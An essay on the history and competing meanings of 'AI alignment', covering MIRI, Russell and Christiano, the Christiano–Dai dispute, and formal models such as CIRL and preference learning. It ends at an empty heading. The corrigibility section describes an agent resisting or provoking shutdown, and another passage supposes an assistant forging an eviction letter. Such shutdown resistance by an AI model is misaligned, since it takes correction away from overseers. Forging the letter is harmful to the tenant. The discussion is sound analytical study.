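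Christiano (2016) was still using the name "AI control" on 14 November, when he posted *Handling destructive technology*, which discussed whether solving AI control merely delays the inevitable need for countries to coordinate. Five days later, in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, he ordered the terms from broadest to narrowest. Safety covered all the risks from AI, control was a part of safety, and value alignment was narrower still, since it meant understanding how to build systems that share human preferences. By these definitions, "alignment" would have been too narrow a name for Christiano's own work.

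Yet some time between 2016 and 2018 Christiano renamed his blog *AI Alignment*. He later said that Bensinger had proposed the change by email. Bensinger had explained the word as a name for the second of Bostrom's two principal-agent problems, the one between the developers and their AI. In that sense "alignment" was about as general as "control" and could replace it. It also dropped the word "value", which had put the term at the bottom of Christiano's scheme. *AI alignment topics*, an undated funding notice by Christiano that a 2017 post linked to, defines alignment more loosely as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". People later argued about how much the word was meant to cover.

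By then Russell's phrase had gained some official standing. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers, company leaders and academics at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI. Under the tenth, "Value Alignment", designers of highly autonomous systems should ensure that the systems' goals and behaviour align with human values for as long as they operate. In his slides for the conference, Russell (2017) repeated his point from Edge that even "subintelligent systems" need value alignment if they work around people, and added that there were strong economic incentives to provide it. Neither the principle nor the slides specified whose values the systems should align with.

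### Who coined it

Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone had used it in public. A longer account from inside MIRI, written after a brief talk with Yudkowsky, matches his recollection. According to this account, Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace "the Friendly AI problem" as the field became established, and both disliked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell then proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, and both began using it.

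These memories may not be fully accurate. Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2014 agenda, skimmed the longer account and replied that it didn't quite match his own recollections, though it was perhaps better than nothing. The accounts also differ on what Russell proposed. In the longer one, he proposed "the alignment problem". Bensinger says that MIRI chose to say "alignment" rather than "value alignment", which suggests that the phrase included "value" when it reached them. The Edge comment fits Bensinger's version better.

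Yudkowsky has also credited Russell. According to the Arbital page, Russell coined "value alignment problem" for the part of the subject that concerns an AI's preferences. In a podcast interview transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky said he called the field "AI alignment", "following Stuart Russell".

Someone who had co-hosted an event with Russell asked him about the name and reported that he denied coining it. This report is second-hand, and the question may have been unclear. Russell may have meant that he didn't coin MIRI's shorter name, or he may have picked up "value alignment" elsewhere, perhaps from Shapiro and Shachter's 2002 paper. His denial and Bensinger's memory may both be correct, since he could have suggested the term to others without inventing it.

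David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who goes by davidad, used published texts to trace how the term spread. By his account, Bensinger picked up "the value alignment problem" from Russell's comment of November 2014, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Christiano was using it in 2016. Dalrymple thought it only plausible that the 2002 paper had influenced Russell. His method misses any spread through conversation. His account also puts Russell's comment before MIRI's change of wording, but the comment's date is uncertain, so the order is too.

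Davidad also observed that Russell never used "alignment" consistently. Russell moved on to "robustly beneficial AI" and "provably beneficial AI", and the subtitle of his 2019 book includes "the problem of control", which is close to the name MIRI says he disliked. Davidad concluded that nearly everyone who now says "AI alignment" got the term at least partly through MIRI.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that their 2014 paper on corrigibility introduced the term "AI alignment problem". Documents from the time give this claim little support. MIRI announced the paper as Friendly AI research, and its agenda drafts still used "Friendly AI" five days later. Yudkowsky's own 2018 remark also points to Russell. The paper does use "aligned" in much the sense the field later adopted, and after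 a decade Soares and Yudkowsky may have misremembered this as introducing the name.

At least one person also remembers Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a better word for the field, but nobody has produced the post. In a surviving Facebook thread from May 2014, Yudkowsky was looking for a name for a different idea, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested "corrigible". The person may be misremembering this thread.

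Most likely, Russell brought the term "value alignment" to MIRI in the autumn of 2014, and MIRI shortened it and made it the name of a field. The evidence for the first part is what people from MIRI remember of a conversation. The second part has better support, because the shorter name replaces the longer one across the agendas, the Arbital labels and the 2016 talk.

### What was wrong with the other names

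On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky explained why he preferred "alignment". He wrote that the word should suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as people must point a rocket once they have built it. He thought "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if the rocket were "already pointed in a bad direction" and people had to wrestle it round. He had made much the same complaint in 2001 about talk of "controlling AIs".

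*Corrigibility* uses a toaster as a more everyday example. If engineers realise that their toaster is going to burn the bread, they should not add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. Soares and colleagues used a shutdown button to show why such competition is awkward. Their agent pursues its ordinary goal unless someone presses the button, after which it gets a fixed amount of utility for shutting down. If the amount is too low, the agent has a reason to prevent people from pressing the button, even if doing so sets back its ordinary goal somewhat. If the amount is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, and it might do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing it. In their simple example, the two incentives cancel only when shutting down is worth exactly as much as the best the agent could do by carrying on. They thought it wiser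 to build a system that never has an incentive to resist.

Yudkowsky objected to the name "AI safety" because it makes the work sound like an extra. He wrote that there is no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building "bridges that don't fall down". Making sure a bridge stays up is part of designing it. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to see their subject the same way, as the problem of building a system that brings about good outcomes. Russell had made a similar comparison in 2014 with nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is an intrinsic part of the research.

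The bridge comparison is fair to the designer, but bridges also have inspectors and weight limits, which are not part of the design. An AI's makers might likewise want to monitor it or restrict what it can do, however well they have built it. According to MIRI's longer account, its people did mean "alignment" to include such measures, as Bostrom's control problem had. If so, the word was a strange choice, because restricting an AI is not a way of directing it toward a goal.

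Bensinger's main reason for shortening "value alignment" was that people might equate the whole problem with value learning, which was only one of the six topics in the 2014 agenda. An AI could learn human values perfectly well and still ignore them, or pursue them with unreliable reasoning.

Another reason Bensinger gave was that "value alignment" could sound as if humans and AI systems both have values and the task is to bring their values into alignment. He found this confusing, because in ordinary speech values belong to people, and "goals" or "preferences" would be more neutral words for what a machine has. Yudkowsky was even stricter, and reserved "values" for what humanity truly prefers.

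He objected mainly to giving machines values and did not discuss whether people might change theirs. But the reading he wanted to avoid is the one closest to the sociologists' use of "alignment", in which two parties adjust to each other. MIRI's short form, "AI alignment", leaves out the second party and refers only to the AI, the thing somebody is going to adjust. "Value alignment" at least refers to values, though it does not specify whose.

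### Aiming more than tuning

MIRI's people thought of alignment as aiming something, rather than adjusting it to match a specification, as a mechanic does when aligning a wheel. Aiming requires a target, but it also requires getting the thing to go where it is pointed, which may be most of the difficulty. Christiano, who came to the word from outside, understood it the same way, and later wrote that the name "was deliberately chosen to evoke 'pointing' your AI in a direction". In his 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares (2017) described the institute's purpose as knowing how to "point" advanced systems in useful directions.

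These explanations may all have come after the name was chosen, since the rocket could have been added to the Arbital page as late as January 2017. The December 2014 agenda contains earlier evidence. It uses the word "alignable" and gives an example in which choosing the target takes no effort. Someone wants an AI to make as much diamond as possible and defines diamond exactly, by its atomic structure. But the AI may represent the world in terms of quantum physics, or in some form that has no atoms in it. The definition then doesn't match anything in the AI's model, so even though everyone agrees on what diamond is, its makers can't direct the AI toward it until they find what corresponds to diamond in the model.

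Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story makes the same point. In Bostrom's familiar telling, people ask for paperclips and get far too many. Yudkowsky believes he came up with the example first, and he complained in the 2018 interview that retelling had distorted it. No serious laboratory would tell a powerful AI to make paperclips. He worried that the builders would try to give it a good goal, fail for technical reasons, and end up with a system that wants something arbitrary and worthless.

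This explains how he could use one word for very different targets. In the same interview he described a narrow kind of alignment, such as getting an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world, and an ambitious kind that ends in a happy intergalactic civilisation. On the Arbital page he said that "good" in "good outcomes" was a placeholder for complicated ideas still under debate. He still believed that there is a right answer about what is good, but he wanted a name for the engineering that people could use before they had found it.

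Russell's phrase is nearer to the mechanic's sense. He spoke of a utility function that may not be aligned with human values, which compares two things of the same kind, like a measured angle and a specified one. "Provably aligned" also requires something definite for the system to be aligned with. In an undated set of slides, under the heading "Value alignment", Russell proposed theorems about "probably approximately aligned learning". The phrase adapts "probably approximately correct", a standard computer science term for a learning method that very likely ends up within a small margin of the right answer. He also proposed to work out how much humans would lose for a given error in the machine's estimate of what they want, and how the loss depends on the machine's intelligence. Measuring error in this way assumes that there is a right answer, though Russell also listed obvious difficulties,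 among them that humans are inconsistent and that values differ between individuals and cultures.

Pointing assumes less than this, but it still assumes that whoever aims a rocket has a destination and can tell whether the rocket is off course. The destination can move, though, and the crew can choose a new one after launch if the rocket still responds to them. MIRI's researchers cared about that possibility, and in *Corrigibility* they described the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals as "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted". They expected people to revise what they had asked for, perhaps many times, and wanted an AI that would accept each revision. But in their picture, people revise the goals because they got them wrong the first time, and then adjust only the machine.

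## Three meanings of the new name, and the quarrel over them

By 2018, people working on the goal problem used "alignment" for three different things. MIRI meant getting good outcomes from powerful AI by whatever technical means work, Russell meant giving machines good objectives that defer to people, and Christiano meant building AI that tries to do what its operator wants. According to MIRI's longer account of the naming, its difference with Russell began as a misunderstanding. The two had understood "Friendly AI" differently, and this became clear only after both had replaced that term with "alignment".

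### Good outcomes by any technical means

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defined alignment as the study of how to develop advanced AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". This definition covers nearly any technical work that helps bring about those outcomes. He even included the debate over how quickly an AI might gain abilities, which isn't about any system's goals. He classed Russell's value alignment as the main subproblem.

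People at MIRI defended this breadth as a way of keeping researchers' attention on results. They worried that researchers could fully satisfy a narrower definition and find that it made little difference to how AI turned out, or could neglect a good way of confining an AI because confinement did not count as alignment. Ordinary speech also gave the broad sense some support. When people call Russia and China aligned, they are describing the countries' circumstances as well as their intentions, and they don't mean that Russia cares about China as much as about itself.

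MIRI's target changed, however. In December 2014, it described an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Soares and Fallenstein added in a footnote that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful, because they did not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or sentient machines. Nineteen months later, MIRI announced its second agenda, on how to make the behaviour of learning systems "aligned with the interests of the operators". Operators are a much smaller group than sentient beings, and what serves them may harm everyone else.

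In that agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagined a team that asks an AI for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not of a plan to build robotic laboratories that ran fast, efficient experiments while badly damaging the biosphere. Taylor and colleagues wanted to specify goals better and to design systems that avoid large side effects when the specification is imperfect. They still asked that systems follow their operators' intentions "without posing risks to society at large". The public's interests, which had been the goal in 2014, were now a limit on what the AI may do.

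MIRI's usage later changed again, to something close to "aimable". According to its longer account, researchers there had come to expect that AI would advance too fast for anyone to work out the details of CEV. They also thought that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, would produce systems far harder to analyse and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. In their view, the urgent task was to get an AI to safely do a few difficult things that would stop other AI systems from destroying the world, and the rest of friendliness could wait.

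Their standard example involves almost no moral philosophy. The task is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cells, though not the molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell needs technology that nobody has, so the AI must be very capable. If it makes the strawberries rather than something else, its makers have managed to direct it. If it then stops, they have also managed to limit it.

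One critic objected that a good AI might fail the last part. About 1.8 people die every second, and an AI that cared about human life would not want to stand by while they did. An AI could also pass the test without caring about anyone, so the strawberry example is far from "beneficial goals". In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith declined to use such a minimal definition. He wanted to know what it would take to solve the problem more fully, beyond getting safe access to one powerful ability.

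### Objectives that defer to people

Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), described the failure of value alignment as giving machines, perhaps by accident, objectives that are "imperfectly aligned with our own". He proposed three principles for avoiding it: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them by observing people's choices.

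Uncertainty makes the machine deferential. A robot that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, since they would do so to prevent something they do not want. Being switched off would not defeat any purpose of its own.

Russell later chose "preferences" over "values". Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell wanted a word for how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", and thought that "values" made people think of moral dilemmas. His target therefore includes many preferences with no moral importance. A household robot that cooks the cat for dinner has misjudged its owner's preferences, because the cat's sentimental value outweighed its nutritional value.

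His best argument for working on objectives is that the alternatives look weak against a very capable machine. Nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure even against ordinary humans. Writing enforceable rules for the machine's behaviour would be like writing loophole-free tax law for superintelligent tax evaders. If the machine's purposes do not conflict with people's, the firewall and the rules matter much less.

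This does not cover everything in MIRI's broad sense. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) grants that a "Dr. Evil" might ignore the safe design, deploy a bad one and destroy the world. Researchers would then have solved value alignment without getting a good outcome.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) gave a narrower definition, later known as intent alignment. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compared A to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned, because "aligned" describes the assistant's motives. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned.

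Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how the phrase is read. On the de re reading, A is trying to buy apples, which H doesn't want. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do whatever H wants, but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano meant the de dicto reading, so A is aligned by his definition. A should also decide whether to ask H first, by weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be, and it may misjudge that too.

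Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise". "Trying" is hard to pin down because an AI's motives may differ from the objective it was trained on, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness but people do not try to maximise it. He found "what H wants" even harder to pin down. His later statements differ on what an AI should be aligned with. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he defined alignment by what "you" want, but his example of failure was an AI working at cross purposes to humanity. His home page describes machines that try to do what we want, "or what we ought to want". The second phrase brings back a moral question that the 2018 definition had mostly left out.

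He defended the narrow sense as a way to separate one urgent problem from others, such as understanding what humans want, that would probably need different techniques. The AI researcher Rohin Shah developed this defence in a comment on the essay. Researchers usually divided the goal problem into defining the right behaviour and then optimising a system to produce it, but then a small mistake in the definition can have terrible results. Shah preferred to divide it into motivation and competence, because an AI that is trying to help but is not very competent will probably make small mistakes. People already manage the motivation part, since someone can sincerely try to help a friend without being able to calculate the best possible action. Shah conceded that his division is informal, whereas the older one can use the mathematics of expected utility.

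The definition also leaves open why A is trying. A later forum post pointed out that, under this definition, a hired assistant who works only for the wage is as aligned as one who shares H's values. The difference matters if H stops paying, because the first assistant then has no reason to keep trying.

### One harmful request

Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant to forge a letter from the city ordering an elderly tenant to leave by Friday. The landlord knows exactly what the letter will do. One assistant forges it and the tenant moves out, while another refuses.

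Taken literally, Christiano's definition makes the forger aligned with the landlord and the refuser misaligned. But Christiano said that by "want" he meant some idealised version of a person's wishes. If the landlord would be ashamed of the plan after thinking it over, refusal might be what he wants in this sense, just as killing Steve was not part of Fred's volition. The operator might instead be the company that runs the assistant. If the company forbids forgery, the refuser is aligned with the company and misaligned with the landlord. But if the landlord is the only operator and would still want the letter after long reflection, the forger is still the aligned one.

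Russell would side with the refuser, because the tenant's preferences also count. In his 2019 book he rejected "loyal AI", which would attend only to its owner's preferences, because some owners care nothing for other people. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Russell's Human Compatible*, criticized Russell for insisting that people cannot allow AI systems that work only to please their owners.

The three principles alone don't rule out the landlord's wishes, though. Russell wrote that some people are evil and that a robot must be able to filter out value systems incompatible with the general welfare. He tentatively suggested a test based on Kant. If everyone gave no weight to other people's well-being, nobody would get much of what they wanted, so such preferences are in a sense inconsistent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* still lists the preferences of evil individuals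 among the open problems. Russell's simplest model has only one human and one robot, so it leaves out the tenant, and the robot would forge the letter.

In MIRI's broad sense, alignment depends on what happens. Forging the letter harms the tenant, and refusing prevents the harm unless the landlord finds another forger. The broad sense differs most clearly from the other two if the assistant forges the letter but a separate program blocks it. The tenant keeps her home, so the developers have achieved a good outcome by technical means. In Russell's sense, the assistant still has a bad objective, and in Christiano's, it is still aligned with the landlord.

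Some researchers think such cases count against the broad sense. One found it odd to call an AI aligned if it wanted to murder everyone but could not get away with it. A defender of the broad sense replied that this sounded like many political alliances.

### Christiano and Wei Dai

When an online forum republished Christiano's essay later in 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, objected to the definition. Dai argued that MIRI had used the broad sense first and that that sense should have priority. He also worried that someone might call alignment the most urgent problem, meaning Christiano's problem, and a listener might think of MIRI's.

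Dai's deeper objection was that the narrow sense left out ways an AI could corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help them. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or offer pleasures as hard to resist as an addiction. It might even produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. In Christiano's scheme these are failures of competence, and Dai feared that researchers would therefore treat them as less important.

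Christiano agreed that the problem was real but thought it needed a separate name. He also conceded that it was bad to use a definition to settle research priorities implicitly, but he and Dai still disagreed about what those priorities should be. Dai thought corrupted values were as dangerous as badly motivated AI. Christiano thought work on motivation was perhaps ten times as cost-effective. Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers on motivation and none on corrupted values, and argued that even on Christiano's figures at least two people should be working on corrupted values. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one.

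As a compromise, Dai proposed keeping "alignment" for the broad sense and using "motivation" for the narrow one. Christiano declined because he thought most existing uses of "alignment" were about pointing an AI in the right direction, so the word should keep the narrow sense. People who wanted a broad term already had "beneficial AI".

They took up the argument again in February 2023, when Dai listed early examples of the broad sense, including Yudkowsky's definition, which was on Arbital by January 2017 at the latest, and Christiano's own funding notice. Christiano accepted that the Arbital usage came before his, but pointed out that MIRI's 2014 definition was about a system that pursues beneficial goals. In 2018 he had called this basically the same as his own definition, because doing what the user wants is one beneficial goal.

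The landlord's letter is a counterexample to that last step, because what this user wants is not beneficial. Dai was right that the broad definition came before the 2018 essay. But the 2014 definition was about what a system pursues, not every means of getting good outcomes, so early usage does not clearly support either side.

Christiano then called the broad definition "extremely bad". Many people in AI think their work helps AI produce good outcomes, so the definition would include nearly all of them. It covers AI ethics and, if greater capability leads to better results, ordinary work on making systems more capable. Christiano added that people who define alignment so broadly cannot complain when others use the word for anything at all. His objection to the definition's breadth is stronger than his account of the term's history. In 2018, Dai had proposed limiting the definition to problems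 that AI makes worse or that AI design could help solve, but work on improving an AI's predictions might still qualify.

### Aimability and goalcraft

*Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, by a writer who goes by Roko (2023), proposed replacing the shared word with two terms. Aimability means making AI systems do what their creator, owner or user intends, "whether or not that thing is good or bad". Goalcraft means choosing goals for AI that lead to the best outcomes. These terms closely resemble Yudkowsky's older distinction between technical and philosophical failures. In Roko's terms, the assistant that forges the landlord's letter is a success of aimability but a failure of goalcraft.

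Roko had run polls on Twitter and found people about evenly split over whether "alignment" meant aimability or the choice of goals. He thought the confusion did practical harm. Most technical work was on aimability, where researchers can improve a measurement and publish a paper, while the choice of goals had no name to attract people to it. Unscrupulous people might then make that choice for everyone. He argued that using one word for both was like putting engine designers and satellite navigation makers into a single field of "Gud Car Studies".

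Roko thought that aiming an AI is independent of choosing its goal, just as an engineer can build an engine without knowing where the driver will go. This seems too simple for several of the proposals. In both CEV and Russell's uncertain machine, the AI learns part of its goal while it works. Christiano's definition needs an account of "what H wants", and he counted the search for one as part of alignment. The strawberry task fits Roko's division much better because its goal is easy to state.

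MIRI's longer account gives another reason not to reduce alignment to doing what a particular person wants. It grants that this definition would be clearer in one respect, since it admits that the same techniques could serve bad ends. But Yudkowsky worried that young researchers might conclude that serious people make AI useful to the powerful, and that anyone who wants AI to do good should go elsewhere. The account suggests accepting that the word covers three overlapping efforts: intent alignment, the strawberry problem and CEV. Separate names would not stop anyone from working on both how to aim AI and which goals to aim it at, but Yudkowsky was worried about which work would keep the prestige of the old name.

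### What each sense assumes

The three senses differ in how much they need of the five assumptions that fit a car wheel.

| Assumption | Broad sense | Russell's sense | Intent alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target exists independently | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Only one target | In part | No | One for each operator |
| Target holds still | No | In the basic model | No |
| Only the system is adjusted | No | Yes | Yes |
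| Deviation can be measured | Roughly | Roughly | No |

The broad sense needs a standard of good that an AI cannot simply talk people out of, or no outcome could count as a failure. People don't have to agree on the whole standard, because agreeing that extinction is bad is enough to recognise the worst failures. For Russell, the target is people's preferences, and Gardels quotes him as saying that a machine could learn a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Russell therefore doesn't need a single set of values, but he does need a way to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

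Intent alignment avoids that trade-off as long as there is one operator. The problem returns when the definition refers to people in general. In an October 2025 talk published as *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, defined alignment as ensuring that AI systems "do what humans want". He then asked which humans, on what topics, and what "want" means. The operator's wishes also need not be complete beforehand, because a question from the AI may prompt H to choose between apples and oranges.

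Intent alignment is the hardest to measure, because nobody can yet observe an AI's motives directly and its mistakes may look like bad intentions. Russell's machine can use people's behaviour as evidence of their preferences, but people often act against their own wishes. A machine that assumed people always act as they wish might conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose.

Only the broad sense includes changes outside the AI, such as the program that blocked the forged letter. In the other two, making a system more aligned means changing its objectives or motives. None of the three requires people to adjust their values to the machine, but people's values may change anyway, so the target of alignment may change too. An AI that tries to do whatever H wants can follow H's changes of mind, but the definition does not specify which changes the AI may cause. Russell dealt with manipulation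 by having the machine maximise the human's original reward function, so that it gains nothing by making people easier to please. The same rule would keep the machine serving preferences that its owner had given up for good reasons. In 2022 Russell listed this as an unsolved problem and asked whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

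## Where a fixed target enters the formal models

A formal model of the goal problem has to specify who knows the target, whether it can change, and how to score behavior that misses it, all of which informal definitions can leave open. A reader can therefore find the assumption that fixes the target and ask what happens without it.

### A game with one hidden parameter

In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed "a formal definition of the value alignment problem", which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only watches. In CIRL, a human and a robot play a game together, and at each step both receive the same reward:

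reward = R(s, h, r; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, h and r are what the human and the robot do, and θ (theta) is a parameter that stands for what the human cares about. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a set of possible values. The human sees which value was drawn, but the robot knows only how likely each one was. The two then try to collect as much reward as they can.

The definition describes the possibilities as "static reward parameters", so the target is fixed. The state of the world changes from step to step, but the reward parameter θ keeps its initial value until the game ends. The human also knows θ exactly before the robot acts, so the robot's whole problem is that it lacks this information.

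In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples infers that she probably cares much more about staples, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to show the robot her preferences more clearly.

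In CIRL, the machine adjusts and so does the human, who changes how she acts in order to teach it, but what she wants stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues hoped for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", which requires a purpose to converge on.

They also tested the idea in simulation, with 500 random settings of θ. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and then the robot acted alone. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that aimed only to maximize reward. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. They could calculate regret because they had chosen θ themselves, but nobody can look up a real person's θ.

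Researchers now usually call such models assistance games. Most early experiments had about ten goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses the basic arrangement, in which a human knows the true goal and a robot has to infer it.

### Being unsure of a taste and having it change

Russell's robot, which learns about coffee by watching its owner, shows that "static" rules out changes in what the owner wants. In the same essay for Edge, he added that a robot with an English owner would learn that tea is desirable in all circumstances. He also suggested giving machines very broad initial beliefs about human values and making them averse to risk, so that they would talk to people at length before doing anything serious. These measures help a machine that is unsure of its target,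 but they don't help it if the target changes.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that its owner prefers coffee or tea, and assumes that a person picks the preferred drink 80% of the time. Each coffee then multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by 0.8/0.2, which is 4, and each tea divides them by 4. The robot sees eight coffees. Then the owner's taste changes, and it sees four teas. If the robot treats the preference as constant, it ends with odds of

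4⁸ / 4⁴ = 256 to 1

in favour of coffee.

Now let the robot allow a 10% chance that the preference switches between one observation and the next. If p is its probability for coffee, then before each new observation it replaces p with 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). It then updates on what it sees, as before. The two robots see the same drinks and reach opposite conclusions:

| Drinks seen | Odds on coffee, constant preference | Probability of coffee, 10% chance of a switch |
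|---|---|---|
| 8 coffees | 65,536 to 1 | 96% |
| Then 1 tea | 16,384 to 1 | 63% |
| 2 teas | 4,096 to 1 | 28% |
| 3 teas | 1,024 to 1 | 11% |
| 4 teas | 256 to 1 | 5% |

The first robot is slow to change its estimate because it assumes the preference is fixed. It counts every tea as evidence, but the earlier coffees keep their full weight, so it would need eight teas to return to even odds.

Because the second robot allows for change, it never becomes more than about 96% sure which drink its owner prefers, and chance can mislead it. Two tea mornings in a row are enough to make it favour tea, and an owner who still prefers coffee will pick tea on both of two given consecutive mornings 4% of the time.

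In CIRL, a static reward parameter θ can describe preferences that change over time, such as wanting coffee for eight mornings and tea after that. But the human sees θ at the start, so she would have to know on the first morning that she would later switch to tea.

Some newer models let the preference change. *ColorGrid* (2025) is a test environment in which an assistant follows a leader whose hidden goal can change. A standard learning algorithm that does well on other cooperative tasks failed to solve the environment when nobody told the assistant the goal.

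The mathematical results are more encouraging. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, lets θ take a new value in every round. The human sees the new value and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before choosing its own. The two therefore have to develop a code in which the human's actions signal the value. For example, the human might put out a mug when she wants coffee and a teapot when she wants tea, and this code works however often her taste changes.

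Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared what the pair earn with what the best fixed code, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Over many rounds, their algorithms reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that amount. They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Their model assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is settled before play begins. The owner may change her mind every day, but never because of what the assistant has done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that without this assumption, there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn. This result is about the worst case, so real people may be easier to help.

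### One score for a divided public

Preference learning, which companies use to train chatbots, usually starts from comparisons. People see two answers and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a reward r, and that

probability of choosing A over B = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If a share P of the choices favour A, the gap that fits best is

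r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

For the coffee drinker who picks coffee 80% of the time, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The other 20% counts as noise in one person's choices.

Suppose instead that 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and each person always chooses the same way. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred A and chose it 60% of the time. The model therefore represents a divided public as one person with a mild preference, and a system trained only to maximise reward would give everyone A.

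More data of the same kind will not reveal the mistake. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when the people comparing answers have different preferences, their choices between two answers at a time cannot show how those preferences are distributed. That requires rankings of three or more answers.

The fitted scores also depend on which other answers are in the comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, with enough data on evenly chosen pairs, the model ranks answers by their Borda count. This old voting rule here amounts to ranking answers by how often they win, on average, against the others.

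Adding a third answer, C, to the example reverses the model's ranking of A and B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the time against each rival, so its average is 60%. B wins only 40% of the time against A but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The model therefore puts B above A, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% of people still prefer A. The "target" that the system learns thus depends partly on which answers the developer includes.

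Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises mostly well-off students on applying to college. These students slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, while poorer students need the information badly. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing it and the other 20% each gain 20 points. Showing it produces an average gain of 3.2 points per user, but users' comparisons favor leaving it out by four to one.

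Several repairs keep a single score for each answer but choose it differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes work by Hollender and Kraiczy, who found a way to reweight the training data so that the scores respect majority preferences. In the example with C, this would rank A first again, but it would not help poorer students, who are a minority.

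Another repair is to maximise the average reward across different types of user. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this often requires information that developers lack, such as who made each comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that with more than three types, any training method that reliably finds the policy with the highest average reward must discard every case in which the types disagree. An example with two types shows how the unanimous cases can be enough to calculate the average. Suppose the first type chooses answer A over answer B 90% of the time and the second does so 30% of the time. Both choose A in 27% of cases and both choose B in 7%. The sum of the two types' reward gaps, ln 9 and ln(3/7), equals ln(27/7), or about 1.35, and half of that is the average gap.

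Other models don't use a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of scores for each answer, so disagreement shows up as a wide range. They tested it on data that combined judgements favouring helpful answers with judgements favouring answers that did not go along with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without being given any information about it. When they made it cautious about answers with a wide range, it was much less likely to prefer the harmful answers that users get by tricking a chatbot. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) is part of a line of work on representing groups in proportion to their size. In the simplest case, such a system would give A 60% of the time and B 40%.

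Preference learning can also drop the assumption that preferences stay constant. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) lets rewards vary over time and gives old comparisons less weight. If each of the coffee drinker's choices counts 80% as much as the one after it, coffee makes up two-thirds of the choices but only 37% of the total weight. The method estimates the person's present preferences and assumes a limit on how much they can have changed.

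### When the system changes the preference

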